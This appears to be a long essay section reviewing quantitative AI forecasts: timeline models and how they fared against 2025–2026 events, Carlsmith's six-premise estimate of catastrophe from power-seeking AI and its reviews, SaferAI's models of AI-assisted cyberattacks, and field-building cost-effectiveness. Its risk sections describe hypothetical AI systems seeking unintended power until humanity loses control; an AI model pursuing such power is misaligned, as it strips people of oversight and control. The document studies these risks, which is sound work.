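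Titotal's critique had not identified the assumption about diminishing returns. Lifland had begun to correct it in the May 2025 update, for which he credits Johnson's suggestions. The correction was the largest single change, adding 13 months to the first method's median and eight to the second's. Titotal saw that update before publishing and objected that most of its new equations were unexplained and that a more complicated model is often worse. But some of the added complexity was needed to fix a serious mistake in the simpler version.

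The group says its views changed more because of these improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI. But later evidence then moved the dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

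## How timeline models have fared against events

A model with known mistakes can still predict well. No AI system has yet reached the milestones that the main timeline models forecast, such as the Automated Coder, so nobody can score the forecast dates. But forecasters also made assumptions about how fast computing power, test scores and revenue would grow, and those assumptions can now be checked against several years of results.

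### Forecasts built on computing power

Before METR measured time horizons, the best-known timeline models started from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimate on reference points from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, based on training a neural network roughly as capable as a brain.

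Cotra's model then calculated when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms. The median date was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because she now focused on a lower bar, AI that can automate AI research.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which now looks much too slow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for language models had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every 30 months cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. The newer estimate applies only to language models, but the difference is big enough to move a forecast by many years.

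Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023, also started from a computing requirement, but it accounted for the help that partly capable AI gives to research. It gave a date of 2040 with Davidson's original inputs, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated ones. The equations have therefore held up better than the inputs. This is a weak test, though, because whoever updates the inputs already knows how fast AI has improved. Checking the formulas in either model would not have revealed these problems.

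### AI 2027 against the record

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
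| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The result depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped them by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they considered these figures a worse guide.

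By August the group's grade had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the rise may have come from dropping the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the software repair test had been a clear miss. The group also acknowledged misses in the story's events. In the story, China's government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

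The wrongly drawn graph also affected the grades. METR's 80% time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a model run that matches the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published. A reader who compared new results with the graph would have concluded that AI progress was well behind schedule, when it was keeping up with that model run.

However, that agreement barely tests the model's most disputed assumption. The exponential and superexponential curves differ by only about 20% after a year, much less than the uncertainty in a single time horizon estimate. A good match in the first year therefore can't show whether growth will far outpace an exponential trend in the third.

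Forecasters can also get a grade below 100% without having been too aggressive. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. If most of the probability lies after the date in a story, events will run behind the story more often than not. The group calculated that at 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, well before the 2030 that Lifland had given for a superhuman coder when the story came out.

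### Most forecasters were slower

Other forecasters mostly did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

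Todd's own forecasts were among those that proved too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

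The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, and even it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then.

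These results favour people who expected fast progress, but they are much weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. AI progress sped up during the period, so forecasts of test scores and revenue all missed in the same direction for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd says he missed because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends.

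Scoring long-range forecasts after 18 months also biases the comparison, because it will expose more forecasts that were too late than too early. A forecast of 2054 is proved wrong as soon as the event happens early, while no one can show that a forecast of 2030 was too early until that year. Todd's scoring of short-range forecasts mostly avoids this problem. It also includes some cautious forecasts that were right, since Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

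### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives its authors' median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median was 2031 in April 2025. He moved it to 2033 in July, after correcting the timeline model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 in November, after early results from the replacement model. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over about the same period, and he said in November that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario.

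In 2026 both moved back:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November milestone is harder than the others because it requires a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of an AI company's coding and also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers.

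New measurements explain only part of the change in April. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, after METR updated its tests and measured newer systems. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. No measurement determines that requirement, so a good part of the update was a change of judgment.

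### Three methods, one set of authors

In August the group added two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and T is the doubling time, the wait is

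T × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version of the method puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

The evidence allows very different values for uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range METR found in a trial, as something like a lower bound. METR thought the trial's results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it is very unlikely that they were effectively working at four times their normal speed. With Kokotajlo's other medians unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030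 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

When the authors put their estimates into the full model, the time horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, was "struck" that the methods agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident in his forecast.

The methods are less independent than this suggests. The same three people chose the parameters for all of them, and someone who already expects the Automated Coder around 2028 may find inputs that produce that date more plausible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes in a footnote that the authors may have had this bias without knowing it. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift parameters.

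Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they share a bias. Suppose each of three methods has a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 1.9 years, hardly better than one method alone.

The three methods also rely on mostly the same model. Each method helps to set how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, and the shared part of the model then calculates when AI will reach that level, including how much AI speeds up its own development. A mistake in the shared part would move all three dates together, so their agreement doesn't rule one out. Within three months, new evidence suggested that this part was wrong.

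### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The evidence came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with an index that combines many test scores into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since.

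METR estimates the increase at 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to do the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concludes that progress has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

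METR then guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of a 0.9 gain is about 0.7, so AI's help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The AI Futures Project took this number from the assessment. The same arithmetic would give 1.3 if the true acceleration were 1.4-fold, or about 1.45 if it were 1.9-fold but AI explained only half of it.

Outsiders can check the acceleration much better than AI's share of it. Anthropic let METR publish the trend in test scores but removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, the figures for important research inputs and some of the evidence on AI's contribution. It also removed the evidence behind METR's conclusion that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers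 move faster. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled how much AI contributed.

### Five days from measurement to forecast

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

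METR's figure did not fit the group's own model. In August, Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The group calculated that the *AI 2027* story reached that level five months later, around April 2027. When the group graded the story in August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind it. The measure went from well behind schedule to five months ahead in one quarter, so it either changed very fast or is very hard to estimate, and probably both.

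The November forecast combines several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much each gain in ability adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
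| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | Mid 2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. To get it, the group discarded the simulation runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 reached that speed, so the result depends on the extreme runs of a model whose predictions had just proved badly wrong. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The simpler extrapolations avoid this weakness, but most of them use Anthropic's data, and staff may overstate their own productivity.

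Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought it "very unlikely" that these would undermine the main conclusions. That assurance is harder to rely on because they could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong, and they haven't identified which assumptions need to change.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting and questioned whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph. He thought they should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing this pace of progress.

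### When a correction moves a forecast the wrong way

The replacement model of December 2025 gave later dates partly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. Some of that reduction came from fixing a bug that had made the old program overstate this help. If METR is right, AI was helping more by November 2026 than the corrected model predicted, so the bug may have made the old program more accurate on this point.

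A bug may make a forecast more accurate by luck, but that is no reason to leave it in place. A bug that pushes dates earlier helps only when the model's other assumptions make progress too slow, and the modeler can't know in advance that they do. A failed forecast is also more informative when the program is correct, because the fault must then lie in the data or the assumptions.

Unknown errors can make a forecast too late as easily as too early, so they are a better reason to widen the range in both directions than to move the median later. In August, Lifland again moved his date later than the model's to allow for unknown errors, though by less than before, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He was glad to have done the same in 2025. Halstead also allowed for unknown factors, cutting the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Three months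 later, both expected something harder than an Automated Coder to arrive in 2027.

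## Models of the probability of catastrophe

The best-known model of AI catastrophe is much simpler than the timeline programs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, split this route into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them, which put the chance of it happening by 2070 at about 5%. Because the only calculation is multiplication, the disputes are about the probabilities and the choice of premises.

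### Six premises and their product

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 75% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
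| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.7% |

Ten percentage points is a small disagreement on questions like these, but adding ten points to the probability of every premise, with a cap at 100%, makes the final estimate about 2.5 times as high. Subtracting ten points from each instead lowers the original estimate to 1.6%.

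Using his own low and high values for the premises, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new probabilities for the premises. Doubling the probability of premise 5 to 80% would have been enough, and so would small increases across several premises, so readers can't tell what he changed his mind about.

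### Premises that rise and fall together

Multiplying the six probabilities is correct only if each was estimated assuming the earlier premises are true, which is hard to do by intuition. Suppose three premises all depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control, which is equally likely to be true or false. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it isn't.

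Each of the three premises has a 50% chance of being true when considered alone. But if the first is true, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If both are true, the chance of the third is 89%. The probability that all three are true is therefore 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% that results from treating them as independent.

Carlsmith lists this among the biases that could affect his estimate. It also makes the model harder for readers to update. He invites anyone with a different forecast to replace his 65% for premise 1. Some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a reader might enter 100%, which raises the result to 7.9%. But if AI arrives decades sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so the probabilities of the later premises should probably rise too. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an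 existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, says he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070.

The six premises also leave out some routes to disaster, such as someone releasing a dangerous system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He told Soares that he doubts they account for close to half of the total risk. If he is right, the omission lowers the estimate by less than a factor of two, which is a smaller effect than moving every premise's probability by ten points. The model also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

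### Does splitting a claim lower the answer?

Soares's main objection is that the method makes almost any claim look unlikely. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%, so the result for n steps ends up near 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5%, which falls between those two figures, reflected the number of steps more than the evidence.

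Soares tested the idea on himself. A three-premise version of the argument gave him 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower figure, then filled it in quickly and got 69%. That drop of eight percentage points is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith had already written a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is weaker evidence against the charge than it seems, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions and admits that he was used to thinking in six steps. He had also reworded the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Soares replied that this doesn't help, because any one of those ways is enough for survival, so moderate probabilities push the chance of survival up towards 63 in 64. A fairer test would list things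 that humanity needs *all* of to survive. Soares's example was at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but pointed out that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if a competent research community managed in less than 20 years. He also argued that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack should be tiny, and nobody should avoid splitting that claim into steps. He thought an author has to work out how many separate uncertainties the argument contains, and that three seemed close to the minimum here.

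Splitting a claim into steps doesn't change its probability if every conditional probability is right, so using many steps is not an error in itself. But each extra step gives the author another chance to forget what the earlier steps imply. When the premises support one another, that mistake usually makes the final estimate too low. There is little evidence on how large this effect is.

### Twelve reviews and a panel of forecasters

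Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report. Carlsmith's index, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, covers twelve reviews that Open Philanthropy could publish. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected estimates from 21 superforecasters. The table shows five of the reviews and the superforecasters' median estimates.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
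|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

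The twelve reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of almost four million. The median is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's figure, but the reviewers disagree so widely that the median is little evidence of who is right.

The table shows where people disagree, which a single overall probability would not. Kokotajlo and the superforecasters gave nearly the same estimates for the first two premises. They disagree most about premise 5, that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control, where their estimates differ by a factor of 19.

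The reviews also provide some evidence on the multiple-stage objection. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and raised the same worry as Soares. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median. This comparison is weaker because multiplying the medians for each stage doesn't necessarily give the median of the forecasters' individual products. Most of the other reviewers' overall figures match their products, probably because they got them by multiplying.

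Lifland objected to the model's structure. He thought it should be built around how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, instead of how it avoids one particular disaster, and that the current framing biases everyone's estimates downwards. Garfinkel's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found the report clearer than almost anything else on the subject but found the meaning of premise 5 unclear. He asked whether humanity would count as disempowered in a world where computer copies of human minds do all the work and hold all the power. Carlsmith called some versions of this an edge case. Two reviewers can therefore give the premise different probabilities by picturing different outcomes.

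Garfinkel also pointed out that large networks of people and machines do most engineering today, as with the International Space Station. If AI takes over such work as a large collection of separate parts, the arguments about how one system acquires bad goals may matter much less. He was generally more optimistic about that case. Carlsmith agreed that the difference might be important, but said the parts could still be hard to understand. The six premises don't distinguish between a single system and a collection of parts, so a reader has to average over the two mentally.

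Carlsmith changed his view only a little in response to the superforecasters' figures. He found their written arguments unpersuasive, was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. But he acknowledged that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it.

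### Why a typical risk can be lower than the average

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability. In 2022, Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, replaced those probabilities with ranges. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each premise. Of these, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew each premise's probability from the spread of answers.

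Conventional summaries of the survey put the risk between about 10% and 50%. Froolow's best estimate was 1.6%, and in more than half of the simulated cases the risk was below 3%. The Future Fund had used 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to force a major change of direction.

Suppose, for example, that a model multiplies the probabilities of six steps, and each probability is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. There are 64 equally likely combinations. The average risk across them is 4.7%, but in 42 of them the risk is 2% or less, because a few low values are enough to make the product small. The seven combinations with at least five high values account for more than half of the average.

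This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that a decision-maker should use the lower figure. Someone who can't tell which of the 64 combinations is true faces a 4.7% chance of catastrophe, because that is how often it would happen across all of them. The typical value does suggest that research into whether the risk is high or low could be very valuable. Froolow recommended such research, and also stressed that even 1.6% is a serious risk and that most work worth funding before the essay would still be worth funding after it.

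A second objection is that drawing each step's value separately ignores correlations between the steps. In the example, if one hidden fact makes all six values high or all six low, each step still has the same range, but the average risk rises from 4.7% to 27%. People who are pessimistic about one step of Carlsmith's argument tend to be pessimistic about others, as Kokotajlo's row shows. Carlsmith had tried a rough simulation of this kind and noted that it missed some of these correlations.

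Critics on the forum where the essay appeared also argued that it treated the six-step structure as certain, and that doubts about the structure would probably raise the estimate. Froolow agreed that structural uncertainty mattered. A follow-up essay changed one structural assumption to allow a solution to the control problem to arrive either before or after dangerous AI, which lowered the estimated risk by about a third. This single result doesn't show whether other structural changes would raise or lower the estimate.

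The survey had flaws too, several of which Froolow pointed out. Some respondents understood "alignment" differently, and nobody could enter a range for an answer. But respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk roughly equaled the product of their estimates for the individual steps. This bears on Soares's charge, because the two figures should have differed if splitting the claim had badly distorted the answers. However, people who answer both questions in one sitting may make their answers agree.

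### Models of AI-assisted attacks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that most research on catastrophic AI risk still expresses uncertainty through narrative or a choice of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. The main exception is research on misuse, where people use AI to cause harm. For cyberattacks, at least, modellers can start from records of past losses.

The research group SaferAI began with a small pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which relied on experts because AI-assisted attacks had so little precedent. Its larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For each type, it calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks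 per attacker, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

The figures for a world without useful AI come from government agencies, police, security companies and the press. These sources are poor because attackers publish little, victims often hide attacks, and different sources give widely different values for the same statistic. To add the effect of AI, the researchers use two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. They tell an expert the hardest task that an AI system can do, and the expert estimates how each factor would change if attackers had that system. No data link the test scores to real attacks, so these estimates depend entirely on the expert's judgment. Neither test covers social engineering, the manipulation of people, which is central to phishing.

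SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. A model of this size needs about 50 estimates from each expert. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then revised their answers after a workshop. One expert entered a value three times lower than the no-AI figure, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

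For the other eight risk models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. The researchers compared it with the human panel on the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because three of the four factors are quantities. If all three were 60% lower, the total would be about one-sixteenth as large. In the full comparison, the human and Claude estimates of the added risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

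The language model also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI. This should be impossible, because it was told to assume that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine models, AI as of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected losses. SaferAI's explanation is that the language model allowed for the possibility that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, and that it often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one.

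The second reason is a modelling artefact. The program calculates the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6, so a much lower top estimate can reduce the average even when the best guess rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best guess for damage per attack without AI is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $30 million. The average is $6.5 million. If the best guess with AI is $2.5 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $4 million, the average is only about $2.6 million. The model would show a 60% drop in damage per attack even though the estimator believes that attacks have become more damaging. The researchers noticed the problem because the result looked odd.

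### What checking there has been

One specialist reviewed each no-AI model, and the researchers usually accepted the suggested changes. One expert also checked all the language model's estimates for implausible values. This is more checking than most AI risk models receive, but it compares judgments with other judgments. SaferAI acknowledges that reviewers who see a finished model may be drawn towards its numbers. The report compares none of its AI-assisted loss estimates with losses that later occurred, and it advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

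They also list many structural gaps. The models assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own. Both assumptions would tend to overstate the harm. The models also can't represent entirely new kinds of attack, which would understate the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that attacks can spread from one connected system to another, so a model of a single target can miss much of the damage.

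Later work has looked at parts of the problem. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) sets out a more rigorous way to evaluate panels of language models that stand in for experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks, using data from public incidents and simulated networks, and to biological weapons, where it concludes that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical minimum.

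### An outcome that nobody can score

An AI catastrophe of this kind would happen at most once, so even the outcome by 2070 will provide little evidence about whose estimate was right. A 1% risk estimate implies a 99% chance of reaching 2070 without a catastrophe, and Carlsmith's original 5% estimate implies a 95% chance, so that outcome would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.04. It would favour the 1% estimate over a 77% estimate by a factor of about four, but this evidence would come too late to be useful.

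Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters explain their estimates to each other for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and neither group persuaded the other much.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not base burdensome restrictions on such numbers, because the people burdened can reasonably reject them. Its objection does not extend to using the forecasts in academic work or private decisions. Carlsmith published his numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" is even harder to dispute, and he asks readers to treat them as very tentative. The reviews support his reason for using numbers, since they show which premises people disagree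 about, but the size of the reviewers' disagreement also supports the essay's doubts about the overall probability.

Some parts of these models could be tested decades before 2070, such as whether AI can do the tasks in premise 1 or whether power-seeking systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage. The cyberattack models are easier to test because companies lose money to ransomware every year. A modeller could publish a forecast for one type of attack and compare it with the next year's losses. Even then, a mismatch could come from bad loss data, better defences or a wrong estimate of what AI adds, and a single year's total would not show which.

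## Cost-effectiveness models in safety funding

A funder who accepts that AI risk is serious still has to decide which projects reduce it most per dollar. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, published models for estimating this for field-building, meaning programmes that bring people into AI safety research. The group had commissioned software that compares student courses, prizes and conference events in a single unit, and the best result is about 6,000 times the worst.

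### A year of research as the unit

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of inputs designed to fool AI systems).

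Other work counts for more or less than this standard. An hour of a professor's time is worth ten of a scientist's, while an hour from an engineer or a PhD student is worth a tenth of a scientist's hour. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system, has a relevance of 10, and research on making AI averse to power has a relevance of 100. Each year of delay reduces the value of work by 20%, because the modellers think early work does the most to shape a young field.

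The program multiplies these weights together and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The model estimates quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) with and without the programme, then divides the difference by the programme's cost. In the simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 to reach 100 scientists and gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of on something irrelevant. Without discounting, that is 0.6 QARYs per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

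| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
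| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Comparison: fund one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: fund one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

According to the Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness table, a $5,200 party does more for AI safety research than a year's work by an outstanding scientist, mainly because the party costs about $15 per participant. The center did not conclude that it should hold only social events, because they are hard to scale up and it wanted the models to support its decisions without determining them.

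### Inputs from "a short moment of thought"

The modellers acknowledged that most of their inputs came second-hand from people who had run such programmes, after "a short moment of thought". They then adjusted these inputs for consistency and to reflect the views of the center's staff. Atlas's organisers were too busy to help. Atlas came last even though, according to the companion study, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the modellers tried to compensate by leaning towards optimism for outside programmes when they were deeply uncertain.

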